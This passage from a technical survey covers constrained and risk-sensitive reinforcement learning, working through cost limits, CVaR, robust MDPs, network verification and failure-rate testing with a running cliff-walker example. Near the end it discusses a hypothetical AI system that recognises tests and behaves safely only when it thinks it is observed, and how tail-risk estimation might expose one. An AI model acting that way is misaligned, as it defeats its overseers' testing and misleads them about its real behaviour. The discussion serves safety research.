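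It therefore takes the edge on about 65% of walks, for an average return of −8.7. Over a thousand walks, about 50 end in a fall, which is all the limit allows. Under an expected-cost limit, training will use all the permitted risk whenever doing so increases reward. If a designer meant 5% as an upper bound to be approached only in bad luck, the walker will still fall on an average of 5% of walks.

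Problems with limits like this one generally call for a coin. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a problem with $M$ limits has an optimal policy that needs at most $M$ more actions than a policy without randomness, so one limit needs only one coin. If the designer forbids coins, the walker must take the inner route every time. The blog post shows that this restriction can make the best available policy much worse. It also shows that checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the limits is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in large problems. According to the post, however, it is hard to get people to accept randomization in something like a self-driving car, where they expect someone to be able to explain each decision.

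### The multiplier as a price

The usual way to train under a limit is to charge for cost. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

and the multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is what the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls "a learned price of constraint violation". Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

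$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\}$$

Here $k$ counts the rounds and $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose $\eta = 100$, the price starts at 0, and the walker always takes the route that is better at the current price. The edge route exceeds the limit by 2.7 percentage points, so the price rises by 2.7 each round. After ten rounds it passes 26, the same value at which a fixed penalty for falling changed the walker's route, and the inner route becomes better. The inner route is 5 points under the limit, so the price drops by 5 after a round there. The edge route is then better again, and two more rounds on it usually push the price back over 26.

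In the long run the walker spends 65% of the rounds on the edge and its average fall rate approaches 5%, but the policy in any single round falls either 7.7% of the time or never. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier guarantees for such algorithms let violations in one round cancel against excess caution in another. Those guarantees cover a policy drawn at random from all the rounds, but give little assurance about the policy in use at any particular moment. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but outside one, as Müller and colleagues put it, driving very carefully in the next episode does not make up for crashing into a wall in this one. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) likewise warns that the method may be unsuitable where safety during training is crucial.

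Working out the right penalty in advance and keeping it fixed doesn't guarantee the policy the designer wants. At a penalty of exactly 26, both routes score the same, and so does every mixture of them, including one that always takes the edge. According to the blog post, in constrained MDPs generally, the policy the designer wants is among the best at the right penalty, but policies that break the limit can score just as well. A fixed penalty slightly above 26 gives the inner route every time, which may be what a cautious designer wanted.

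Several methods try to reduce the oscillation directly. Müller and colleagues add a bonus for randomness in the policy and a term that shrinks the multiplier a little each round, so that the policy shifts gradually with the multiplier instead of flipping. They prove that total violations then grow more slowly than the number of episodes, even when safe episodes can't offset violations in others. The proof requires that the problem be small enough to list every state and that some policy satisfy the limit with room to spare. The ordinary multiplier responds only to the accumulated excess over the limit, so it always reacts late. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) uses a technique from control engineering to make it respond sooner, adding terms for the present excess and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC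 Lagrangian Methods* (2026) generalizes this with a controller that also estimates outside disturbances, tested so far only in simulation.

The problem gets harder when each state has its own multiplier, which is necessary for the limit to hold in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that using a network to set the multipliers makes the oscillation worse, partly because the network can set them too high for safe states near a hazard. The paper adds a quadratic penalty for violations to steady training.

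A limit of zero seems natural for a true catastrophe, but *ReLOAD* (2023) explains that if every policy has some expected cost, the penalty per unit of cost can then only rise, and training increasingly ignores the task. The walker avoids this problem because its inner route has no risk. If that route led to one fall in a million walks, the penalty would keep rising until staying at home scored better than either route. A coding agent with permission to delete files has the same problem, because hardly any plan for its task has exactly zero chance of losing data.

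### What an average hides

A low average is compatible with severe harm that happens quite often. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, a paper on preserving safety while fine-tuning language models, give a short proof. Let $Z \ge 0$ be the harm in one case, $\mu$ the limit on its average, and $\tau$ the level above which harm is severe. Choose any frequency $\alpha$ with $\alpha\tau < \mu$. Now let the harm be slightly more than $\tau$ with probability $\alpha$ and zero otherwise:

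$$Z = \begin{cases} \tau + \epsilon & \text{with probability } \alpha \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \mathbb{E}[Z] = \alpha(\tau + \epsilon)$$

For a small enough $\epsilon$, average harm stays within the limit $\mu$, but severe harm still occurs with probability $\alpha$. For example, suppose the limit is 1 and the severity threshold is 10. If harm of 11 occurs in 9% of cases and no harm occurs in the rest, the average is 0.99, which is within the limit.

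If harm is never negative, the average still gives some protection, because harm can exceed $\tau$ in at most a fraction $\mu/\tau$ of cases, which is 10% in this example. This bound fails when good behaviour counts as negative harm, because enough very safe cases can then offset any number of bad ones. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, raise this objection to limits on a language model's expected harmfulness.

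*Saute RL* (2022) shows the gap between averages and tails in practice. Its authors trained a simulated car to reach goals while avoiding hazards, and recorded the safety cost during training:

| Training method | Mean cost | Exceeded in 10% of cases | Exceeded in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Lagrangian with CVaR | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
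| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The PID method cut the mean cost by almost a third compared with no limit, but the cost in the worst 1% of cases rose. Sauté adds the remaining safety budget to the state, so the policy can respond to how much is left in the current run. The methods had similar task scores.

### Limiting how often harm is severe

A chance constraint limits the frequency directly:

$$\mathbb{P}(Z > \tau) \le \alpha$$

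This rules out the distribution in the proof if the designer sets $\alpha$ below 9%. But it treats all harm above $\tau$ alike, so losing one important file and losing the whole disk may count the same. It is also still a budget. Each walk has at most one fall, so the expected number of falls equals the probability of a fall, and a 5% chance constraint permits the same 65% of walks along the edge as the limit on expected falls.

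Training needs a smoother version, because a small change in the policy usually leaves the count of violations in a batch unchanged. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with something that is never smaller. For any $\beta > 0$, the quantity $e^{\beta(Z-\tau)}$ is at least 1 when $Z > \tau$ and is positive otherwise. Its average is therefore at least the frequency of severe harm, and the chance constraint holds whenever

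$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta(Z-\tau)}\big] \le \alpha$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\beta$ turns this into a limit on the entropic risk:

$$\rho_\beta(Z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta Z}\big] \le \tau + \frac{\log \alpha}{\beta}$$

Entropic risk is a kind of average in which bad outcomes count exponentially more. Here it is for the walker's original penalties, 1 per step and 10 for a fall:

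| $\beta$ | Edge | Inner |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 11.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 15.4 | 10 |

The choice flips at a $\beta$ of about 0.2. Unlike a 5% limit, that number means little by itself, and it changes with the units. A designer who measured harm in cents instead of dollars would need a $\beta$ a hundred times smaller.

Entesari and Fazlyab also avoid the multiplier's delay. They treat the models that satisfy the smoothed constraint as a safe set and apply a barrier condition to training, with the model's parameters in place of the robot's position. The training step changes only when it would use up the remaining slack too fast, and the correction has the same closed form as the one for a robot's velocity. With exact gradients and continuous updates, a model that starts within the limit stays there. Real training estimates the gradients from small batches,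 which adds noise, so Entesari and Fazlyab suggest a safety buffer.

### Averaging over the worst cases

CVaR takes account of both how often bad outcomes happen and how bad they are. At risk level $\alpha$ it is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. The formula that made it practical comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, used it to choose portfolios. For a return $G$ it reads

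$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_z \Big\{\, z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z - G)_+\big] \Big\}$$

where $(x)_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The best $z$ is the return that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ from the rest. The formula replaces a search for the tail with an ordinary average that training can optimize, adjusting $z$ along with the policy.

On the edge route the return is −18 with probability 7.7% and −8 otherwise. At $\alpha = 0.05$, setting $z = -18$ gives −18, because no return falls short of it. Raising $z$ to −17 makes the result worse, at −17 − 20 × 0.077 × 1, or about −18.5. So the CVaR is −18, as it should be when the worst 5% of walks all end in a fall. On the inner route every walk returns −10:

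| Route | Expected return | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | −8.8 | −18 |
| Inner | −10 | −10 |

The edge has the better average, but the inner route has the better CVaR at any risk level below about 39%. CVaR also rules out the coin flip that the cost limit allowed. When 65% of walks take the edge, 5% of all walks end in a fall. These falls make up the whole of the worst 5%, so the CVaR returns to −18.

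This protection weakens for disasters rarer than $\alpha$. If falls happened on 0.08% of walks, they would make up only a small part of the worst 5%, and the edge route's CVaR would be about −8.2, better than the inner route's −10. For disasters this rare, using CVaR at 5% is like taking the usual average with the penalty for a fall multiplied by 20, so the designer again has to get the size of the penalty right.

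### Learning from a small tail

Optimizing CVaR takes a lot of data. The standard method runs a batch of episodes and learns only from the worst fraction $\alpha$, so when $\alpha$ is 5%, a batch of 400 yields 20 episodes to learn from. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a second problem, called blindness to success, in which the policy may never learn from the episodes that went well.

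One example is a maze with a short path that a guard watches in 20% of episodes. The guard deducts a random number of points, 32 on average. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step deducts 1, up to a total of 32. The short path has a higher average return, but the long path has a better CVaR. Early in training, as many as 90% of episodes reach neither the guard nor the target, and all of these have the same low return. The standard method weights each bad episode by how far its return lies below the cutoff for the worst 5%. When the worst 5% all have the same return, that return equals the cutoff, so every weight is zero and learning stops. An episode that happens to find the long path is among the best in its batch, so the method discards it because it learns only from the worst 5%.

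Greenberg and colleagues prove that this trap is hard to escape by luck. If the worst 25% of episodes share one return, the risk level is 5% and each batch has 400 episodes, the chance of escaping at any point in a million training steps is below one in ten million. Language agents with pass-or-fail rewards seem especially exposed. If an agent fails 30% of its tasks, its worst 5% are all failures with the same score, so CVaR at 5% gives it no signal for improving.

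The training method is at fault, because the long path does have the best CVaR. Greenberg and colleagues start by optimizing the ordinary average and gradually lower the risk level, which lets the policy find successful strategies first. They also sample difficult conditions more often, such as episodes with an expensive guard, and reweight the results to correct for it. In the ideal case, this makes up for the twentyfold loss of data. Their method learned faster than standard CVaR training and reached higher average returns and higher CVaR in the maze, a driving task and a server-allocation task. It requires control over the training conditions. A developer with a simulator has that control, and one who can choose what hours a test car drives has some of it.

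### Preferences that reverse

If a plan maximizes expected return, the rest of the plan is still optimal when the time comes to carry it out. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of a task one step at a time, depends on this property. It isn't guaranteed for a plan that optimizes the CVaR of total return.

Suppose the designer cares about the average return over the worst half of outcomes. Before the walk there is a 40% chance of a storm, and in a storm the total return is −30 whichever route the walker takes. The worst half of outcomes then consists of all the storms and the worst sixth of the calm days. If the walker plans to take the edge route, falls make up almost half of that sixth, so the inner route is better, at −26 against −26.5. If the day then turns out calm, the worst half of the remaining outcomes includes many walks without a fall, and the edge route is better,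 at −9.5 against −10. The walker that planned to take the inner route now prefers the edge, even though the routes haven't changed and it has learned only that there is no storm.

Cost limits can cause the same problem. Once the walker's coin has come up "edge", its chance of a fall is 7.7%, so a planner that reapplied the 5% limit would reject the plan it had just chosen. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that under limits on expected frequencies, the only optimal policy can violate the principle that dynamic programming relies on, whereas limits on what happens along the actual run don't have this drawback. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) notes that a decision maker with inconsistent preferences must either abandon its earlier resolutions or give something up to bind itself to them. A system that replans as it goes may therefore not follow the plan its developer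 approved.

One sound remedy is to fix $z$ in the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula at the start and add the running total of rewards to the state. The objective is then an ordinary expectation, so dynamic programming works. In the storm example the best $z$ is −10. Only returns below −10 count against a route, so the walker stays on the inner path when the day turns out calm. But the running total can take any value, which makes the state space much larger.

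A 2015 method by Chow and colleagues seemed to avoid that by tracking a risk level between 0 and 1 in place of the total, and many later algorithms adopted it. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that the method can return the wrong policy no matter how finely the risk levels are divided. CVaR is the lowest average return that an imaginary opponent can produce by reweighting the outcomes, multiplying each probability by at most $1/\alpha$. The opponent should choose the weights after the policy is fixed, but the method has the opponent choose first, so the policy can adapt to that choice.

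Their counterexample has one decision. With probability one half, the agent receives 10. Otherwise it can decline a gamble and receive 0, or accept it and either lose 50 with probability 0.4 or win 100 with probability 0.6. At a risk level of one half, accepting has a CVaR of −14 and declining has a CVaR of 0. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the method gives 4. If the opponent puts less than 60% of the weight on the case with the gamble, declining yields more than 4. If it puts more weight there, it has less room to raise the probability of the loss, and accepting yields more than 4. The method's value assumes the agent can decline in the first situation and accept in the second, which no single policy can do.

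Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the error to how the method assigns risk levels along different histories. They proved that its estimate is never below the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also gave a three-action example in which no single policy of this kind is optimal at every initial risk level. They recommend training for a chosen level instead. Hau and colleagues confirm that methods that track the running total remain correct.

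Another remedy is to apply the risk measure again at every step, to the value of everything that follows. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that this "dynamic" risk is consistent over time and needs no memory of the past, but can be much more conservative and is harder to interpret. Taking the worst 5% at each of three steps can mean judging a plan by one run in 8,000. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) starts with a policy that no other policy uniformly beats and constructs step-by-step risk measures under which that policy is consistent. So a policy chosen by its total risk need not be incoherent, although the designer has to know the policy before building the measures that justify it.

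### Disasters missing from the data

All of these measures use probabilities that training estimates from experience. As Godbout and Durand note, CVaR multiplies the likelihood of an outcome, so it has no effect on an outcome with probability zero. Suppose the record consists of ten trips along the edge that happened to pass without a fall. The CVaR of the edge route is then −8 at every risk level, its entropic risk is 8 for every $\beta$, the measured rate of violations is zero, and a Lagrangian multiplier that starts at zero stays there. A more cautious setting doesn't help, because the record contains no falls for it to emphasize.

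Sampling difficult conditions more often, as Greenberg and colleagues do, works well when the disaster is rare but a simulator can produce it. It fails when the simulator leaves the disaster out. The designer can also apply CVaR to each walk's closest approach to the drop instead of to its return. All ten of those edge walks came within one cell of the drop, while every walk on the inner route stayed three cells away, so this measure ranks the inner route higher even with no recorded falls. This method uses near misses as evidence, but only for dangers that the margin function already covers.

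A third reply is to plan for events that are missing from the record. Using CVaR already amounts to planning against an opponent who can reweight known outcomes. A designer can give that opponent more power, for example by letting it make the ground slippery where no walker has slipped before. Someone must then decide which unrecorded events are plausible enough to include.

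## Mathematical results: planning for the worst plausible environment

A robust MDP replaces the designer's single model of the environment with a whole set of models, called the uncertainty set. The designer then looks for the policy that does best if the worst model in the set turns out to be true:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}[G]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the uncertainty set, $P$ is one model in it, and $G$ is the return. Versions of the idea date from the 1970s, but most current work builds on *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005). Designers estimate transition probabilities from limited records, and both papers address the risk that a policy that is best for the estimate will do badly when the estimate is slightly wrong.

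For the walker, the designer estimated a 1% chance of a fall at each step along the edge. Suppose the designer is sure only that the true figure is no higher than some limit. An imaginary opponent sees which route the walker takes and then picks the worst figure allowed, which is always the limit itself:

| Highest plausible chance of a fall per step | Walks that end in a fall | Edge, worst case | Inner, worst case |
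|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | −8.8 | −10 |
| 2% | 14.9% | −9.5 | −10 |
| 2.75% | 20% | −10 | −10 |
| 5% | 33.7% | −11.4 | −10 |

The robust choice switches to the inner route at about 2.75%. The margin here is how much model error a decision can tolerate. Taking the edge is still right if the true chance of a fall is twice the estimate, but wrong if it is three times as high.

The robust planner's objective does not include distance to the drop. If the inner route took 12 steps instead of 10, the planner would choose the edge even with a limit of 5%, because the edge's worst-case return of −11.4 is better than the inner route's −12. A third of all walks might then end in a fall. A robust MDP protects the return against a wrong model, but it prevents catastrophes only to the extent that the reward penalizes them.

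### Why the opponent must choose separately in each state

Iyengar proved that the robust problem has its own Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s') \,\big]$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains the plausible probabilities for what follows action $a$ in state $s$. The update is a contraction, and it is also cheap. For the sets Iyengar studied, the inner minimization typically multiplies the computation by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of states. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, report a similar result for a broader class, which their algorithms often solve only a logarithmic factor more slowly than an ordinary MDP.

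The equation works only if the opponent's choice in one place never restricts its choices elsewhere. This property is called rectangularity, because in a rectangle the range of one coordinate doesn't depend on the other. It lets the planner use dynamic programming, as in an ordinary MDP.

Rectangularity can make the opponent stronger than the designer intended. Suppose the designer believes that only one of the eight cells on the edge route may have a loose stone, which raises the chance of a fall there to 5% and leaves the others at 1%. The edge route then has a worst case of −9.1 and beats the inner route. A rectangular set can't limit the loose stone to one cell, so it has to allow for loose stones in all eight. That brings the worst case back to −11.4, and the walker takes the inner route.

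A milder form, s-rectangularity, lets the opponent choose separately for each state but not for each action within it. For example, a room might have two doors, one of which leads to a reward of 1, though the designer doesn't know which. If the opponent can choose separately for each door, it puts nothing behind either, and every policy is worth 0. Under s-rectangularity it must choose one arrangement for the whole room, so a policy that picks a door by coin flip gets 1/2 on average. Ho and colleagues note that this restriction usually gives better policies, but that the best policy may have to choose its actions at random.

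Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses a similar example to show what a fixed policy can miss. If the same door is right every time, a walker that remembers its first attempt gets the full reward from then on. But rectangularity allows the opponent to rearrange the doors at every visit. Iyengar acknowledges that this assumption is often wrong, since many environments are unknown but don't change. He proves that it doesn't affect the worst case for a policy that always acts the same way in the same state. It lowers the worst-case reward only for systems that could have learned from what they saw.

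Without rectangularity, even working out the worst case for one given policy is NP-hard in general, a result Ho and colleagues credit to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013). Grand-Clément presents a proof that uses a map of towns joined by one-way roads. A traveller makes no decisions and earns 1 whenever she is in her home town. The opponent sets the probability of each road, but the probabilities on the roads into each town must add up to 1, as well as those on the roads out. The rule for incoming roads links the opponent's choices at different towns, so the set isn't rectangular. Later rewards count for less, so the opponent tries to keep the traveller away from home as long as possible. The most it could achieve is a tour that visits every other town once before returning. Computing the worst case would therefore show whether such a tour exists, and no efficient method for that problem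 is known.

In an earlier paper, *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), Grand-Clément showed that rectangular sets are the only ones that work with dynamic programming in full generality. Some special cases remain manageable, such as a cap on how many times the environment may depart from the estimate during a run. The designer with one loose stone needs this kind of cap.

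### Risk and robustness as the same calculation

Optimizing CVaR, the average over the worst cases, can be interpreted as planning against an opponent who reweights outcomes. Two papers work out how that opponent affects the individual steps of an MDP. *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, by Osogami, covers entropic risk and risk measures that the planner reapplies at every step. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, by Chow, Tamar and colleagues, covers the CVaR of the total over all steps.

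| What the opponent may do | Matching risk measure |
|---|---|
| Multiply any probability by up to $1/\alpha$, afresh at every step | CVaR reapplied at every step |
| Multiply probabilities so that the factors along any one run have a product of at most $1/\alpha$ | CVaR of the total return |
| Change the probabilities freely, but pay for the size of the change | Entropic risk |

The mistake that Hau and colleagues found in the work of Chow and colleagues affects the algorithm for finding the best policy but not the equivalence, which holds for each fixed policy.

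Suppose a fall required three slips in a row, each with a 1% chance, for an estimated risk of one in a million. At $\alpha = 0.05$, an opponent with one budget for the whole run can multiply that risk by 20, to one in 50,000. An opponent with a fresh budget at each step can raise the chance of each slip to 20%, which makes the risk one in 125. This is why Chow and colleagues call the step-by-step version very conservative.

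The single-budget measure can also be the more cautious one. On the edge route, one slip causes a fall, and a slip can happen at any of eight steps. The step-by-step opponent can raise the probability of a slip to at most 20% at each step, so some walks still avoid a fall and the result is −16.3. The single-budget opponent can put all the weight on the 7.7% of walks that end in a fall, since this requires multiplying their probability by only 13, and the result is −18. Which measure is more cautious depends on whether a disaster requires one unlucky event or several.

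For entropic risk, the opponent's payment depends on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $D(q \,\Vert\, p) = \sum q \log (q/p)$, which measures how far the altered probabilities $q$ are from the estimate $p$:

$$\rho_\beta(Z) = \max_q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_q[Z] - \tfrac{1}{\beta} D(q \,\Vert\, p) \Big\}$$

(Osogami's paper prints the factor as $\beta$, but its definition of entropic risk requires $1/\beta$.) At $\beta = 0.3$, the opponent raises the share of edge walks that end in a fall from 7.7% to 63%. This raises the average penalty to 14.3. Subtracting 3.3 for the opponent's change to the probabilities gives the edge route's entropic risk of 11.0.

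These equivalences are useful in practice because a designer who can't say what a risk level of 5% should mean may find it easier to say how wrong the model could be, or vice versa.

### Adversarial training

Driving from camera images involves far too many states to solve the robust Bellman equation exactly. Adversarial training replaces the exact minimum with a search. One algorithm looks for conditions under which the current policy does badly, another trains the policy on those conditions, and the two alternate. Grand-Clément's notes explain why reinforcement learning can also do this search. When the set is rectangular and the policy is fixed, the opponent's problem is itself an MDP, where the opponent's actions are choices of transition probabilities and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward.

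The search tries only some of the environments in the uncertainty set, so training can only account for the worst case it finds. If the search never tries a chance of a fall above 2%, training scores the edge route at −9.5 and leaves the walker there, although the true worst case in the set is −11.4. An opponent that misses the worst case always makes the policy look safer than it is. Likewise, when the policy is a language model and the opponent is a program that writes hostile web pages, the model trains only against the tricks the program finds. Robust preference optimization applies the max-min idea to human preference data instead of an environment.

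### Choosing the set

The most common objection to robust MDPs is that they are too cautious. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis "overly pessimistic" because it treats the environment as an adversary, and instead averages over the set of plausible environments. Averaging removes the pessimism, but it also removes the protection against the worst case. If the chance of a fall is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5%, the edge route averages −9.8 and is again the better choice.

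A better reply is to use data to choose the size of the set. Iyengar keeps every model whose KL divergence from the observed frequencies is below a threshold, chosen so that the set contains the true model with, say, 95% confidence. The threshold is inversely proportional to the number of observations. One slip in 100 recorded steps gives a set that includes slip probabilities up to about 3.5%, so the walker goes inland. Ten slips in 1,000 steps lower that limit to about 1.7%, and the walker can take the edge. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, show that with such sets the policy will do no worse than its computed worst case, with at least the chosen confidence. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, argue that the usual confidence regions are larger than this guarantee requires, and use Bayesian methods to build sets that keep the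 guarantee and give better policies.

The method fails when it is most needed to guard against catastrophe. If the 100 recorded steps contain no slips, the estimated slip rate is zero. Any model that allows slips then has infinite KL divergence from the estimate, so the set shrinks to the one model in which slips never happen. The resulting plan is less cautious than it would be if one slip had been recorded. But if the true rate were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no slips in 100 steps.

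Sets with other shapes avoid this. Ho and colleagues also treat sets that limit the total absolute change in the probabilities. If that limit is 0.1 at each step, the opponent can move 5% of the probability to a fall even when the record contains no falls. But unless the designer rules it out, the opponent can do this anywhere, including three cells from the drop. Because the inner route exposes the walker for two more steps, its worst case is −14.0, compared with −11.4 for the edge, so the robust planner chooses the edge. To get the intended answer, the designer must add that a slip moves the walker only one cell. No general formula for the size of the set can supply this fact about how slipping works.

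Recent theory has made more progress on how much data is needed to learn inside a given set. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed, with separate analyses for small and large sets. It assumes a generative model, a simulator the algorithm can query at any state and action. It also covers the extreme case where a policy is judged by the worst path that could occur at all. Large sets make learning difficult because the data must include even very rare outcomes. If a slip has a 1% chance, for example, a KL limit above about 4.6 lets the opponent make it certain, so the algorithm needs data that contain a slip. An outcome with a one-in-a-million chance takes about a million samples to appear once.

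None of the sets described above was built for a language agent, and it is unclear whether such a set exists. The standard method requires repeated observations of the same action in the same state. When the state is the full text of an agent's history, almost every state occurs only once, so there are no frequencies to build a set around.

A developer could instead list faults that might occur in the environment, such as a command stopping halfway, another person editing the file, a missing backup, or a web page containing hostile instructions. Iyengar's theory allows such a finite list, and one of these faults resembles OpenAI's simulated user who makes conflicting edits. But a rectangular opponent could make every command fail and every backup disappear at once, and the best policy against that may be to do nothing. Capping the number of faults in each task would be more realistic, as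 it was for the loose stone.

The list would also have to account for an environment that responds to the agent. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) points out that robust MDPs typically assume the environment model doesn't depend on the policy. But people who work with a careful agent may stop reviewing its commands and give it wider permissions, so the same mistake would do more damage than when the developer wrote the list.

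## Mathematical results: what a check after training can establish

A developer who cannot supply a margin function or a believable set of environments can still train a system for its task and then check whether it is safe enough to use. The most ambitious check is a mathematical proof that it is safe enough.

### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated range. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied it to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The networks take in the speed and course of the aircraft and any nearby intruder, and either recommend a turn or report "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that "clear of conflict" never appears when the intruder is sufficiently close and on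 a collision course. The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the range that produces the forbidden output. If an exhaustive search finds none, the property holds.

The network's hidden units make the check difficult. Each one adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive (the unit is then "active") or zero otherwise. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the whole network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly find a counterexample or rule one out. But an exact search has to account for every pattern.

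For example, suppose a network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two hidden units, which compute $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$. The network outputs their sum, and the property to prove is that this output never exceeds 1.5.

| Active units | Inputs that allow this | Largest output |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Second only | −1 to 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

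No pattern allows an output above 1, so the property holds. Two units give four patterns, but the 300 units in each ACAS Xu network give $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues show that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network. Their algorithm works well in practice because it lets units' values violate their rule temporarily and corrects them as it goes. It splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only when necessary, and many units never need splitting. It handled networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are often used for images.

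A faster method calculates the range of values each unit can take, layer by layer, instead of tracing patterns. Each hidden unit in the example lies between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2. This bound is correct and takes one pass to compute, but it doesn't prove the property because it allows both units to reach 1 together, which no input can cause. The bounds tend to get looser with each layer. A proof from a loose bound is as sound as one from an exact bound, but if the bound doesn't prove the property, the developer can't tell whether the network is unsafe or the bound is too loose. Developers can also train a network so that loose bounds are enough, which moves part of the check into training.

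Katz and colleagues proved facts only about the advice, but a collision also depends on the sensors, the other aircraft and whether anyone follows the advice. As with the walker's barrier function, a proof that the edge policy never chooses a step towards the drop would not cover slips. The developer could add slips to the model and prove a bound on falls, but the bound would rely on the assumed 1% chance of a slip being accurate.

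It is possible, at least in principle, to prove that a language agent never outputs a particular delete command, but "never deletes a file the user still needs" is not precise enough to prove. A large language model also has far more units than the networks that exact methods have handled.

### Counting failures

Testing doesn't require a model of the world or access to the network's weights. The developer only has to run the system and recognise a failure. If the system fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, it gets through $n$ trials without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

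$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. If the true rate were above $3/n$, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time.

The walker's edge policy passes a 20-walk test about 20% of the time. Showing that the fall rate is below 5% takes 59 walks without a fall, a test that the edge policy passes less than 1% of the time. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Even that rate may be too high, since a system with that failure rate and a million requests a day fails once a day on average.

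The formula's bound depends on the number of independent trials. Suppose a developer runs an agent 10,000 times in each of 300 scenarios and sees no failures. If the scenario largely determines whether the agent fails, those three million runs provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials would, and the bound is about 1% instead of one in a million.

A difference between test and use weakens the bound further. If some situations are up to 100 times as common in use as in the test, the bound becomes 100 times larger. If a situation never came up in the test, the test gives no bound for it.

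The worst case is a system that can recognise tests. Suppose it behaves well whenever it detects a test, and it detects 99.9% of them. Only one trial in a thousand then shows how it behaves in use, so three million trials without a failure only support a bound of one in a thousand on its failure rate in use. The developer would need to know the detection rate to calculate even this bound.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

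A check might still detect a system that behaves safely only when it thinks it is being tested. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, points out that such a system will occasionally mistake a test for real use. Its chance of causing a catastrophe in a test would be tiny, but much higher than a benign system's, because a benign system is very unlikely to cause a complicated catastrophe by accident. If someone could estimate probabilities that small, even a rough estimate could distinguish the two systems.

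The classical technique is importance sampling. Suppose the walker has a one-in-a-million chance of falling. The developer runs a simulator that raises the chance to one in ten, and counts each fall as 1/100,000 of a fall to correct for the change. A thousand walks produce about 100 falls, which count as about 0.001 of a fall in total, or one in a million per walk. In general, if $p(x)$ is the probability of an outcome under the real system and $q(x)$ is its probability under the altered one, each failure counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ of a failure.

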